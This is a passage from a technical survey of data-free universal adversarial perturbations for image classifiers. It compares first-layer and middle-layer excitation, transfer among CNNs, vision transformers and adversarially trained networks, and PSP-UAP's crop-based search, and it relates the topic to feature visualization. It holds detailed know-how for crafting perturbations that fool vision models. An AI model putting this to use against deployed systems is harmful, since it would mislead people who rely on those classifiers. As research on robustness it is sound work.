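| 0.7 | 95.20% | 93.79% | 89.16% | 87.05% | 91.30% |
| 1 | 92.87% | 71.88% | 88.88% | 85.34% | 84.74% |

Exciting the first layer alone changed no more labels than random noise does. Adding the first-layer term to the classification loss raised the average by 6.6 points, but most of that came from VGG-19, which gained 22 points. The other three networks gained 0.3 to 2.3 points, so a single poor training run on VGG-19 could account for much of the improvement.

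Raising the first layer's average response is evidently not enough. Borkar and colleagues showed through their filter repairs that some first-layer filters matter much more than others, and rewarding a generator for the average over all channels doesn't specifically train it to disturb those filters.

The evidence on transfer is more favourable, though less direct. Hashemi and colleagues compared their patterns with those from GAP, the generator method they had built on. With ResNet-152 as the source, the fooling rate on VGG-16 rose from 70.45% to 86.19%. With VGG-16 as the source, the rate on ResNet-152 rose from 30.32% to 36.34%. The first-layer term may have contributed to these gains, but Hashemi and colleagues don't report how well their generator transfers without it.

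### When the target is a copy of the source

Exciting the first layer works much better when the target network began as a copy of the source network. Developers often fine-tune a network already trained on a large collection of images, continuing its training on a smaller set for a new task. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) computed universal perturbations on three such networks before fine-tuning, then tested the perturbations on copies fine-tuned for ten tasks, such as recognizing car models, pet breeds or house numbers.

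Their basic search maximizes the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖₂², where f₁ is the list of first-layer activations and x is an ImageNet photograph, so the method does use images. The budget for δ is 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They chose the first layer because fine-tuning changes the weights of shallow layers less than those of deep ones.

On the fine-tuned copies of ResNet-101, the basic version caused an average error rate of about 67%. Three versions of Fast Feature Fool, which excites all the layers, caused error rates of 40% to 49%, and the boundary-based search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues caused 44%. When Ban and Dong also made the pattern excite the first layer in the presence of noise images with varying brightness and contrast, the average rose to 72.20%. These are error rates, not fooling rates, so they include photographs that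 the network would have mislabelled anyway. The improved pattern's results varied by task, with errors on about 90% of images in several tasks but on only 11.4% of the house numbers.

They also varied the depth directly, by dividing each network into five blocks and running the search on one block at a time. This makes it a better test than TRM-UAP's cut-offs. On the fine-tuned copies, the attack worked better the earlier the block was. On ImageNet, which was used for the original training, the middle blocks worked best. The best depth depended on the target, even though the search and the source networks were the same.

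One of the three networks was a vision transformer, and the first-layer search raised the error rate of its fine-tuned copies to 94%. Over-activation can evidently disrupt some transformers, although TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP largely failed on DeiT3, another vision transformer. The two experiments differ in how the networks were trained, the perturbation budget and the use of photographs, and any of these could explain the gap.

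Ban and Dong explain their results by how similar the gradients computed on different photographs are, since each gradient gives the direction in which to change the pattern. For ResNet-101, the average cosine similarity between these gradients was 0.61 with the first-layer loss, but at most 0.12 with Fast Feature Fool and about 0.002 with the boundary-based search. High similarity is unsurprising in the first layer, because a photograph affects the gradient there through only one layer of ReLUs, while in a deep layer it does so through every layer of ReLUs up to that point.

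If photographs agree on the direction, it matters less which ones the search uses, and it should be easier to do without them. But agreement doesn't reliably predict success on fine-tuned networks. Ban and Dong report a positive correlation across eight methods, but it depends entirely on their own method. Among the other seven, the correlation is about −0.2. The method with the lowest agreement, a variant of the boundary-based search, had the second-highest error rate.

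Stable first-layer weights also don't fully explain why the attack survives fine-tuning. On STL-10, an image dataset with ten everyday classes, one network labelled 55.02% of perturbed images correctly after five rounds of fine-tuning but only 28.96% after nineteen. Its accuracy on clean images rose by 1.63 points over the same period. If the shallow layers had barely changed, the later layers must have become more sensitive to the disturbance they received.

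### The case for middle layers

Two networks trained separately have no weights in common, and for them the middle layers seem to work best. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators to maximize

‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖₂²

where f_l is the list of activations in one chosen layer l. This rewards any change in the activations, including a decrease. Their generators also make a different perturbation for each image, so the results show which layers are useful for transfer without showing that the same layers are best for a universal perturbation.

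They tried about five positions in each of five source networks, with a perturbation budget of 10, and tested the resulting perturbations on the other networks. Perturbations made at the first and last positions transferred less well than those made in between. The best position depended on the source network but hardly on the target, so an attacker could find it without access to the target. At their chosen positions, the average fooling rate on other networks was 86.8%, compared with 73.5% for GAP, which works on the classifier's output.

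Nakka and Salzmann explain this as a compromise. Shallow filters are similar in most networks, but causing errors by disrupting them takes a larger perturbation. The deepest filters differ more between networks. Filters in the middle, which respond to textures, are still widely shared and easier to disrupt. Mopuri and colleagues' measurements in VGG-16 fit this account, because a universal perturbation changed the shallow layers least relative to their original response.

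Their measurements of similarity also differ from those of Hashemi and colleagues. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two layers group a set of images. For each layer, it records which images produce similar activations, and then it compares the two records. The result is 1 when they match exactly. The layers don't need the same resolution or the same arrangement of channels. Nakka and Salzmann applied it to 500 photographs, comparing five positions in VGG-16 and five in ResNet-152 with five in DenseNet-121. The table gives the closest match for each position:

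| Position in the network | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Fourth | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Last | 0.58 | 0.74 |

By this measure, the middle layers of different networks are at least as alike as the earliest ones. The networks don't diverge sharply after the first layer, so it is hard to choose a cut-off based on where they diverge. Similarity alone also doesn't determine the best depth, because ResNet-152's last position has a closer match in DenseNet-121 than its earliest position does, yet attacks on the last layers transfer relatively poorly.

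These results also fit TRM-UAP's settings, even if shallow layers are not especially important. Nakka and Salzmann found that the best position in VGG-16 was the eighth of its 13 convolutional layers, and TRM-UAP's positive sum includes roughly the first ten. In VGG-16, at least, the middle layers that TRM-UAP keeps could contribute as much to its transfer as the shallow ones.

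## When do these perturbations transfer to other networks?

Data-free perturbations transfer well between the convolutional networks that researchers usually test them on. The best method changes about 70% of the labels assigned by networks other than the one used to make the perturbation. The perturbations transfer much less well to vision transformers and to networks trained to resist attacks, where they often change fewer than 20% of labels.

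### Transfer between early networks

Mopuri and Garg computed a Fast Feature Fool pattern on each of five networks and tested it on the other four. The 20 fooling rates averaged 41.31%. Mopuri and colleagues repeated the test with GD-UAP, using Gaussian noise in the search and adding ResNet-152 as a sixth network. The 30 fooling rates averaged 45.13%, but including ResNet-152 lowered this average. On the 20 network pairs in both tests, GD-UAP averaged 50.2%, about 9 points more than Fast Feature Fool.

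In the table below, "as source" is the average rate of a network's pattern on the other networks, and "as target" is the average rate of the other networks' patterns on that network.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool, white-box | As source | As target | GD-UAP, white-box | As source | As target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 81.6% | 41.3% | 48.1% | 91.9% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 87.0% | 50.9% | 48.4% |
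| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 44.4% | 35.7% | 71.4% | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 41.5% | 38.9% | 63.1% | 49.0% | 44.7% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 36.7% | 39.7% | 64.7% | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-152 | – | – | – | 37.3% | 32.6% | 37.3% |

VGG-F and CaffeNet, the small early networks, were the easiest to fool with either method. The Fast Feature Fool pattern made for VGG-16 changed almost as many labels on VGG-F (46.49%) as on VGG-16 itself (47.10%).

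ResNet-152 was both a poor source and a hard target, probably for different reasons. Every pattern made on another network had its lowest fooling rate on ResNet-152. ResNet-152 was a poor source because GD-UAP's search on it was weak. The resulting pattern changed 37.3% of ResNet-152's own labels, no more than the average pattern made on another network, and the patterns from CaffeNet and VGG-F did slightly better. With the later PSP-UAP, ResNet-152 was the best source of the five networks tested, so its earlier poor result as a source was due more to GD-UAP than to the network.

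### The same architecture trained on different photographs

Mopuri and Garg also tested how much a pattern depends on the photographs that trained its source. They computed patterns on networks trained on ImageNet and added them to the 20,500 validation images of Places-205. The targets had the same architectures but had learned to recognize Places-205's scene categories. The table shows how far the fooling rate moved between the two tests, in percentage points:

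| Architecture | Fast Feature Fool | Boundary-based search with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 3.96 | 18.89 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.10 | 24.50 |
| CaffeNet | 18.59 | 30.05 |

The CaffeNet figures are less informative because the target was an AlexNet, which differs slightly from CaffeNet. For the other two architectures, the data-free pattern's rate changed about a quarter as much as the image-based pattern's.

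The image-based patterns started with higher fooling rates, however. If the changes in fooling rate were all decreases, the image-based pattern that uses decision boundaries still changed about 59% of labels on the Places-205 version of VGG-16, compared with about 43% for the data-free Fast Feature Fool. Fast Feature Fool kept about 92% of its original fooling rate, and the boundary-based pattern kept about 76%.

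### How PSP-UAP makes a pattern

Lee and colleagues argue that patterns made with noise or jigsaws overfit to the source network because these inputs lack the varied content of real photographs. PSP-UAP takes its stand-in images from the unfinished perturbation instead, since a network assigns different classes to different crops of it. The search starts from random values within the budget and repeats these steps:

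1. Add the current pattern δ to random noise.
2. Cut ten random regions out of the result and enlarge each to full size. These are the stand-in images x₁ to x₁₀.
3. Add δ to each stand-in image, then rotate the sum by up to 6 degrees, rescale it by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or cut it into a 2 by 2 grid and shuffle the blocks.
4. Give each stand-in image a weight that is larger if δ has little effect on the network's output for it.
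5. Adjust δ to increase the activations, then clip it to the budget and shrink it if it has saturated.

To compute the weight in step 4, the search runs the network on the transformed stand-in image with and without δ. If P is the list of class probabilities without δ and Q is the list with it, the weight is

w = 1 / D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ_c P(c) × log( P(c) / Q(c) )

and c runs over the classes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ. If δ produces a divergence of 5 for one stand-in image and 0.5 for another, their weights are 0.2 and 2, so the image that δ has barely affected gets ten times the weight.

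The published loss is

L(δ) = −Σₙ Σᵢ log( wₙ × ‖aᵢ(T(xₙ + δ))‖₂ )

where T is the transformation from step 3 and aᵢ is the list of activations in layer i. As written, this formula doesn't produce the intended weighting. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a fixed wₙ only adds a constant to the loss and leaves the gradient unchanged. If the gradient also passes through wₙ, the extra term pushes δ towards changing the output less, which is the opposite of the aim. The weight would have the intended effect if it multiplied the logarithm instead. Lee and colleagues found that weighting usually raised the fooling rate, so their program may differ from the printed formula.

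The transformations may help transfer because they act on the sum of the image and the pattern. The pattern therefore has to activate the network strongly at several sizes and angles, not just when it lines up exactly with the source's filters. In tests with ResNet-152 as the source, the transformations made GD-UAP and TRM-UAP worse when applied to plain noise, but better when used with pieces of the pattern. Lee and colleagues also report that the transformations sometimes lower the white-box rate while improving transfer.

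### How well PSP-UAP transfers

Each row of this table gives the results for one source network, with white-box rates in bold:

| Source | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | **91.77%** | 76.56% | 74.07% | 49.20% | 66.00% |
| VGG-16 | 50.40% | **96.26%** | 92.60% | 74.10% | 64.89% |
| VGG-19 | 48.93% | 94.55% | **94.65%** | 67.13% | 58.83% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.82% | 88.59% | 87.35% | **85.65%** | 76.00% |
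| GoogLeNet | 65.22% | 78.43% | 79.26% | 57.63% | **81.43%** |

ResNet-152's pattern changed more labels on VGG-16 than on ResNet-152 itself. AlexNet was the hardest network to fool on average, although the nearly identical CaffeNet was one of the easiest in the GD-UAP tests. This difference may come from the networks rather than the method, since the two teams used separately trained versions. Patterns made from images and tested on the same five networks also fool AlexNet much less often than the VGG networks.

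The next table compares averages over the five white-box tests and the 20 transfer tests. SGA-UAP and AT-UAP-S are image-based searches that Lee and colleagues include in their comparison. The figures for DM-UAP and the rerun of the boundary-based search come from Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

| Method | Photographs in the search? | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM-UAP | no | 86.4% | 60.0% |
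| AT-UAP-U | no | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| PSP-UAP | no | 90.0% | 70.4% |
| Boundary-based search | yes | 69.4% | 39.8% |
| AT-UAP-S | yes | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| SGA-UAP | yes | 95.9% | 63.9% |
| DM-UAP | yes | 95.9% | 64.3% |

SGA-UAP and DM-UAP each beat PSP-UAP on all five source networks, but PSP-UAP beat each of them on 14 of the 20 transfer pairs. Photographs evidently aren't necessary for good transfer. The comparison doesn't show that they hurt transfer, because PSP-UAP also transforms its inputs, and the image-based methods might transfer better if they did the same. PSP-UAP's advantage depends on the source network, and with GoogLeNet, SGA-UAP transferred slightly better (71.8% against 70.1%).

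PSP-UAP transferred less well among four other convolutional networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3. It changed an average of 56% of labels over the 12 source-target pairs, compared with 45% for TRM-UAP. Patterns from the same four sources changed 66% of labels on the original five networks, so the rate was lower mainly because the four networks are harder targets. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 increased PSP-UAP's average transfer rate among the four networks from 43% to 82%.

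### Which way round is the TRM-UAP table?

Liu and colleagues state that the rows of their transfer table are targets and the columns are sources, but Lee and colleagues reprint the same numbers with the rows as sources. The difference doesn't affect the average over all pairs, but it does change the results for individual networks. For example, the result for transfer from ResNet-152 to AlexNet is 27.31% under Liu and colleagues' labels and 53.56% under Lee and colleagues' labels. VGG-16 is the best source under the first labeling and one of the easiest targets under the second.

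Liu and colleagues published their code as *Truncated Ratio Maximization UAP* (2023). Its documentation explains how to choose a source and a target but not how to read the table. Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the rows are sources.

Lee and colleagues made a TRM-UAP pattern on ResNet-152 and applied JPEG compression as a defence. With compression, the pattern changed 53.57% of AlexNet's labels, almost identical to the 53.56% in ResNet-152's row. If the rows were targets, the rate without compression would be 27.31%, and the defence would have nearly doubled it.

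The other comes from comparing the table with DM-UAP's results on the same five networks. If TRM-UAP's rows are sources, the two methods agree on which direction of transfer has the higher fooling rate for nine of the ten pairs of networks, but if the rows are targets, they agree for only one. Lee and colleagues' reading is therefore very probably right, although only a rerun of the original tests would settle it.

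### Where transfer fails

Lee and colleagues also tested how patterns made on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer DeiT3 transfer. The last column is the average over the five older convolutional networks:

| Source | Method | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Older networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | TRM-UAP | 40.71% | 10.10% | 34.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B | PSP-UAP | 86.57% | 13.94% | 59.49% |
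| DeiT3 | TRM-UAP | 14.18% | 6.73% | 36.01% |
| DeiT3 | PSP-UAP | 19.98% | 9.54% | 43.05% |

The PSP-UAP pattern made on ConvNeXt-B changed 86.57% of that network's labels but only 13.94% of DeiT3's. The pattern made on DeiT3 changed even fewer of DeiT3's labels (9.54%), yet it changed 43.05% of labels on the older networks, about as many as Fast Feature Fool changed in its transfer tests.

ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, also resisted DeiT3's pattern fairly well, so the difference isn't only between transformers and convolutional networks. Newer training methods or greater accuracy may protect both networks. Comparing a transformer and a convolutional network trained in the same way would help separate these possibilities, but Lee and colleagues didn't do this.

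Patterns made with image-based methods transfer similarly from transformers to convolutional networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues made DM-UAP patterns on four transformers and tested them on the same five older networks. Average fooling rates ranged from 39.5% to 54.6%, compared with 64.3% for patterns made on the convolutional networks.

*NAT* (2025) trains generators that each try to disrupt a single neuron, and tests them on 41 networks. The 20 best generators changed between 50% and 82% of labels on ResNet-152, but only 14% to 27% on Swin and 13% to 20% on DeiT, both transformers. This is indirect evidence about universal perturbations, because the generators make a different perturbation for each image. It does show that weak results on transformers aren't just a consequence of using one pattern for every photograph.

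**Adversarially trained networks.** Ensemble adversarial training trains a network partly on images altered by attacks on several other networks. Lee and colleagues tested PSP-UAP's ResNet-152 pattern on two networks trained this way. It changed 19.8% of labels on a version of Inception-v3 and 13.1% on a version of Inception-ResNet-v2. TRM-UAP's pattern changed 17.0% and 11.5%. PSP-UAP's pattern from ResNet-50 changed 42.32% of labels on an ordinary Inception-v3, but the comparison is only approximate because the source networks differ. Lee and colleagues don't report how random noise affects the two adversarially trained networks, but the lower rates are close to those it produces on older networks.

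### Newer encoders

Lee and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations may inherently transfer poorly to vision transformers, whether or not they are made using photographs. Other work shows that universal perturbations can transfer between transformers if the attack is designed for that kind of network. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single pattern that disrupts the features of several transformer-based encoders, which are networks that turn images of tissue into lists of features for tasks such as classification. The search for this pattern uses images, but adding more of them made no significant difference.

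The pathology pattern often looks like a grid aligned with the boundaries between the transformer's patches. It could depend on the size and position of the patches, and if so, it might fail on convolutional networks. The study tested only transformers and left convolutional networks for later work.

Universal perturbations also transfer between CLIP encoders, which learn from pairs of images and captions. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports a single perturbation that works across different CLIP encoders, kinds of image and tasks. An earlier attack, AdvCLIP, assumed access to the original encoder and targeted fine-tuned versions of it, which is an easier kind of transfer. *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer than earlier methods between models that combine images and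 text. These results show that one perturbation can work against several newer encoders, but they do not show that maximizing activations without images would find such a perturbation.

### What could explain transfer?

Liu and colleagues attribute transfer to shared shallow features. If a pattern excites filters that two networks have in common, it should affect both. Similarity is symmetric, so this explanation by itself predicts similar transfer in each direction. But the PSP-UAP results are often lopsided. The pattern made using AlexNet changed 76.56% of VGG-16's labels, while the pattern made using VGG-16 changed only 50.40% of AlexNet's. Shared features could still contribute if some searches produce stronger patterns or some targets are easier to disrupt.

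Mopuri and colleagues tested a hybrid network whose early filters are fixed rather than trained, and GD-UAP patterns still changed at least a quarter of its labels. The perturbations can therefore transfer to some extent without trained early filters, although the fixed filters may respond to some of the same patterns as trained ones.

Perturbations don't always transfer best within an architecture family. They do transfer well between the VGG networks. With PSP-UAP, VGG-16's pattern changed 92.60% of VGG-19's labels, and VGG-19's changed 94.55% of VGG-16's. Mopuri and colleagues also noticed that GD-UAP's patterns for the two VGG networks look alike, while those for other networks look very different. But ResNet-50's PSP-UAP pattern changed only 60.90% of ResNet-152's labels, compared with about 82% of each VGG network's.

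A third possibility is that many networks have a **general sensitivity to strong texture**. If so, the same targets should be easy to fool whichever network produced the pattern. This fits the results for PSP-UAP, where the VGG networks were the easiest targets for patterns from AlexNet, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. The same was true of SGA-UAP, which uses photographs. A general sensitivity to texture would also explain why DeiT3's pattern works on older networks but not on DeiT3 itself.

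The most direct evidence comes from patterns that have no source network. Zhang and colleagues found that simple repetitive patterns, made without any optimization, can fool deep networks. Tsuzuku and Sato's single waves are plain repeating textures that can change about as many labels as Fast Feature Fool's patterns do in transfer, though the waves were chosen with the help of images. Repetition can also improve patterns that do have a source network. *Texture Re-scalable* (2024) optimizes a small texture and tiles it across the image, which considerably improved the fooling rate and transfer of both data-free and image-based methods.

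JPEG compression lowered the fooling rate of ResNet-152's PSP-UAP pattern by 27 points on ResNet-152 itself, 15 on VGG-16 and only 2 on AlexNet. The part of the pattern that works on AlexNet therefore seems to be coarser than the part that works on ResNet-152. This suggests that a single pattern can combine broad textures that affect many networks with finer detail that matters more for some of them.

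The lopsided results offer a further test of the texture explanation. In its simplest form, the rate for a pattern from network A on network B would be

R(A→B) ≈ s(A) + t(B)

where s(A) is the strength of A's pattern and t(B) is how easily patterns in general fool B. The difference between the two directions would then add up across networks. With PSP-UAP, AlexNet's pattern did 26 points better on VGG-16 than VGG-16's did on AlexNet, and VGG-16's did 14 points worse on ResNet-152 than ResNet-152's did on VGG-16. AlexNet's pattern should therefore do about 12 points better on ResNet-152 than ResNet-152's does on AlexNet. It actually did 10 points worse, a discrepancy of about 21 points.

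Across all ten sets of three networks among the five, the same calculation gives an average discrepancy of about 11 points for PSP-UAP but under 3 for DM-UAP. Because fooling rates can't exceed 100%, some discrepancy would remain even if the explanation were right, but this limit applies to both methods. The strength of the pattern and the sensitivity of the target therefore account for most of the asymmetry in DM-UAP's transfer, while PSP-UAP's transfer also depends on which two networks are involved.

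## How do these perturbations relate to feature visualization?

Feature visualization makes an image that strongly excites a chosen part of a network, to show people what that part responds to. Like the search for a data-free perturbation, it usually starts from random noise, keeps the network's weights frozen and changes the input by gradient ascent. But feature visualization can produce recognizable fur, eyes or balls, while a data-free search produces a faint texture that changes a network's answers. The results differ because the two searches maximize different things and constrain the image differently.

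### Which activations does the search maximize?

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximization its name. They took small networks trained on handwritten digits or patches of natural images, chose one unit and looked for

x* = arg max h(x), with ‖x‖₂ = ρ

Here h(x) is the weighted sum going into the unit, before the nonlinearity, and ρ is the average length of a training example. Without a fixed length, the search could keep raising h just by increasing the picture's contrast. Most of the nine random starts they tried for each unit led to roughly the same picture. When they fed each finished picture back into the network and recorded the responses of all the units, it mainly excited the unit it was made for.

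Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a network trained on ImageNet. They maximized the score S_c of one class, c, minus a penalty for strong contrast:

x* = arg max S_c(x) − λ‖x‖₂²

Simonyan and colleagues maximized a class's score rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes. If a class has a score of 2 and the only other class has a score of 0, the first class has a probability of 88%. Lowering the other score to −2 raises this to 98%, although the picture contains no more evidence for the first class. When they tried maximizing the probability, the pictures were less clear.

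Google Research lists other optimization targets, including a whole channel (one filter's activations at every position) and a whole layer. The whole-layer objective comes from DeepDream, which starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever the layer already responds to in it.

| Method | What the search maximizes | What limits the input |
|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | h(x), the input to one unit | ‖x‖₂ = ρ |
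| Simonyan and colleagues | S_c(x), the score of one class | the penalty λ‖x‖₂² |
| Google Research, channel | the activations of one channel | random transformations and a search over frequencies |
| DeepDream | ‖aᵢ(x)‖₂², the squared norm of one layer | varies |
| GD-UAP | log ‖a₁(δ)‖₂ + … + log ‖a_K(δ)‖₂ | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10 |

DeepDream's objective is the closest to GD-UAP's. For a single layer, the two objectives rank all pictures in the same order, because the logarithm of a squared norm is twice the logarithm of the norm. With several layers, GD-UAP's objective is half the sum of the logarithms of each layer's DeepDream objective. GD-UAP is therefore roughly DeepDream applied to all convolutional layers at once, with a tight limit on each pixel.

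### Why the pattern need not show any one detector

A squared norm depends mostly on the channels with the largest responses. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, of which 96 have an activation of 1 and four have an activation of 10. The squares add up to 96 + 400 = 496, so the four strong channels contribute 81% of the total, compared with 29% of a plain sum. Each strong channel also has ten times as much influence on the next step of the search as each weak one, because a channel's weight in the gradient is proportional to its activation.

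The pattern will therefore mainly reflect a few channels, but it may not show clearly what any of them responds to. Suppose one pattern gives the four strong channels activations of 12, 0, 0 and 0, while another gives them 7, 7, 7 and 7. Visualizing the first channel would favour the first pattern. GD-UAP would favour the second, because its squared activations add up to 196, compared with 144 for the first. The second pattern could be a blend of four textures, none of them easy to recognize.

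Combining layers adds to the mixing. In VGG-16, the same pattern has to excite 13 convolutional layers, whose filters respond to anything from edges to whole objects. The picture alone doesn't show which channels the pattern excites most, but one can list them and visualize each one separately to see which detectors the pattern reflects.

### What the budget does to the picture

The type of limit also affects what the picture shows, even for a single filter in the first layer. The filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x. If the picture's ordinary length is fixed, as in the method of Erhan and colleagues, the best picture is proportional to w. The search therefore recovers the filter itself. If no pixel value may go beyond 10, the best picture is

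x = 10 × sign(w)

For weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1, the first limit gives pixel values in the ratio 9 to 3 to −1. The second gives pixel values of 10, 10 and −10. The weakest weight gets as much contrast as the strongest, so the picture shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

In deeper layers, the best picture isn't a simple function of one filter's weights, but the budget has a similar effect. The search pushes each pixel value in whichever direction increases the objective, within the limits of −10 and 10. Many values end up at one of these limits, as the saturation in GD-UAP's search shows. Feature visualization can use the full range of brightness, so its pictures can have smooth shading, and some parts can matter more than others.

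The limit can also encourage fine detail. Google Research compared the directions in which one objective rises fastest under different measures of distance. Measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel produced more high-frequency detail than using Euclidean distance. A likely reason is that the steepest direction then depends only on the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which turns slight differences between neighbouring pixels into full contrast. GD-UAP's optimizer, Adam, has a similar tendency because it moves pixel values by similar amounts whether their gradients are large or small.

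Google Research also uses Adam, but adjusts the strengths of different frequencies instead of individual pixels. It scales the frequencies to match their usual strengths in photographs, where broad patterns are much stronger than fine ones, so equal steps in every frequency change the picture mostly in broad patches. The same optimizer can therefore produce a noisy or a smooth picture, depending on how the search represents the image.

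### High-frequency patterns

Unconstrained feature visualization also produces something like an adversarial pattern. Google Research found that optimizing an image only to excite a neuron fills it with noise and meaningless fine patterns that the network responds to strongly. If the optimization runs long enough, the image also shows some of what the neuron detects, but the fine patterns dominate. Google Research considers these patterns closely related to adversarial examples.

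Their cause is only partly understood. During backpropagation, each pooling layer, and each layer whose filters skip positions, leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Repeated steps can build these checkerboards into the image.

Much of the research on feature visualization has aimed to suppress such patterns. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several penalties because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognizable images. Google Research describes three kinds of restraint:

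- **Penalizing fine detail**, either by charging for differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at each step. This also weakens real edges, though a bilateral filter preserves them better.
- **Transforming the image at random** before each step. Google Research shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and rescales it by up to 5%. A pattern that works only at one exact position then gains little.
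- **Using a model of real images**, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the model.

GD-UAP applies none of these to its perturbation, though with the range prior it does blur and rotate some of the noise. Smoothing tests on GoogLeNet showed that the perturbation relies heavily on the fine detail that feature visualization tries to remove. PSP-UAP is an exception, because the transformations it uses to improve transfer are nearly the same as those that make visualizations legible.

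Adversarially trained networks generally give cleaner feature visualizations, even without penalties or transformations. This is consistent with the link between universal perturbations and these images, because adversarial training discourages strong responses to small changes in the input. It is also consistent with PSP-UAP's weak transfer to such networks.

### What do the perturbations look like?

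With the contrast stretched for publication, the perturbations appear as brightly coloured textures that repeat, with variations, across the whole image. Convolution makes this repetition likely because a filter applies the same weights everywhere. A texture that excites it in one place will excite it elsewhere too, and the norm includes every position. A first-layer channel in VGG-16 has 224 × 224 positions, so an activation of 1 at each contributes as much to the norm as a single activation of 224. Filling the image with a moderately exciting texture therefore increases the norm more than drawing one very exciting object. Repetition across the image doesn't have this advantage when visualizing a single neuron at one position.

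The textures differ greatly between networks, but those for VGG-16 and VGG-19 look alike. Mopuri and colleagues suggest that this is because the two networks have similar architectures, but the likeness was judged by eye from one pattern per network. A stronger test would be to make several patterns for each network and check whether a VGG-16 pattern differs more from a VGG-19 pattern than from another VGG-16 pattern. The patterns for networks that label every pixel in an image also vary with the architecture.

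The texture can also change during a search. Lee and colleagues show PSP-UAP's patterns for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 at several stages, and observe that the early ones are more varied. They also note that the finished perturbation can become visible in large plain areas of a photograph.

### What do the labels of crops mean?

PSP-UAP uses crops of the unfinished pattern in its search because Lee and colleagues believe that different regions contain different semantic content. Their main example is a pattern made on DenseNet-121, 900 steps into the search. The network labelled the whole pattern "safe", but labelled enlarged crops of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Lee and colleagues compare this with a photograph that contains several objects. Their heatmaps of the areas that most influenced each label differed even between crops with the same label.

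The labels alone are weak evidence of semantic content, because the classifier divides a total probability of 1 among 1,000 classes, with no option for "none of these". One class can rank first with a probability just above 0.1%. Lee and colleagues give a score with each label, but they don't report the labels and scores for crops of plain noise, which would show how the network responds when there is nothing to recognize.

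Enlarging a crop also changes the scale of its texture. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels would repeat every 32 pixels after a fourfold enlargement and excite different filters. Crops of different sizes could therefore get different labels even if the texture were perfectly uniform. A fair control would crop a uniform texture in the same way, or scramble the perturbation while keeping its mix of coarse and fine detail. The example also comes from an early stage, when the patterns are more varied, so the labels of crops from a finished perturbation might differ less.

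Other evidence suggests that the labels aren't arbitrary. "Brain coral" was also the dominant label for a Cosine-UAP pattern on VGG-16, but VGG-16 rarely gave that label to photographs with strong random noise, so it isn't just a default label for unrecognizable images. Brain coral has winding grooves on its surface, so a repeating texture could well provide some of the evidence the network uses for this class. This is a modest kind of semantic content, because the texture raises the score of a class but doesn't contain a recognizable coral, puck or safe.

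The crops gave higher fooling rates than plain noise in tests with ResNet-152 as the source, though the benefit was smaller for AlexNet. In other searches, jigsaws of coloured patches also work better than noise, even though they have no semantic content. The crops may therefore help because they have edges and textures, regardless of which classes the network assigns to them.

### Class impressions

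Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, used feature visualization directly to make data-free perturbations. Their method has two stages. The first makes images called class impressions by maximizing the score of one class:

CI_c = arg max S_c(x)

This is the objective of Simonyan and colleagues without the penalty. The search starts from noise covering the full 0 to 255 range. It randomly rotates the image by up to 5 degrees, rescales it, crops it and shifts its colours. It also adds noise of up to 10 in either direction, so the image has to keep its class under a disturbance as strong as a universal perturbation.

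The search stops when the network's confidence in the class reaches a level drawn at random between 55% and 99%, which gives a mix of easy and difficult examples. The resulting images contain many natural-looking patterns at various positions and angles, but they don't look like photographs. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that an image contains an object people would recognize.

Ten impressions for each of the 1,000 classes give 10,000 images. In the second stage, these replace photographs in training a generator, which turns ten random numbers into a perturbation with a budget of 10. The main loss is

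L = −log( 1 − p_c(x + δ) )

where x is a class impression and p_c is the probability of the label it had before the perturbation. The loss falls as the network becomes less confident in that label. A second term rewards the generator for making perturbations that affect the network in different ways.

The visualizations here serve as training data, and the perturbation comes from an objective on the classifier's output. A class impression has no limit on its magnitude and would hide a photograph if added to it at full strength. The method still shows that feature visualizations contain information that carries over to real images, since the generator is trained without photographs.

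On the five networks used in most comparisons, the method changed an average of 73.9% of labels, about 9 points more than GD-UAP with Gaussian noise and about 10 points less than Cosine-UAP with jigsaws. Most of the lead over GD-UAP comes from ResNet-152, where the method changed 60.72% of labels and GD-UAP changed 37.30%. The three methods use different objectives, so these results don't show that jigsaws are better stand-ins than class impressions. But they do show that a high fooling rate doesn't require pictures made to represent all 1,000 classes.

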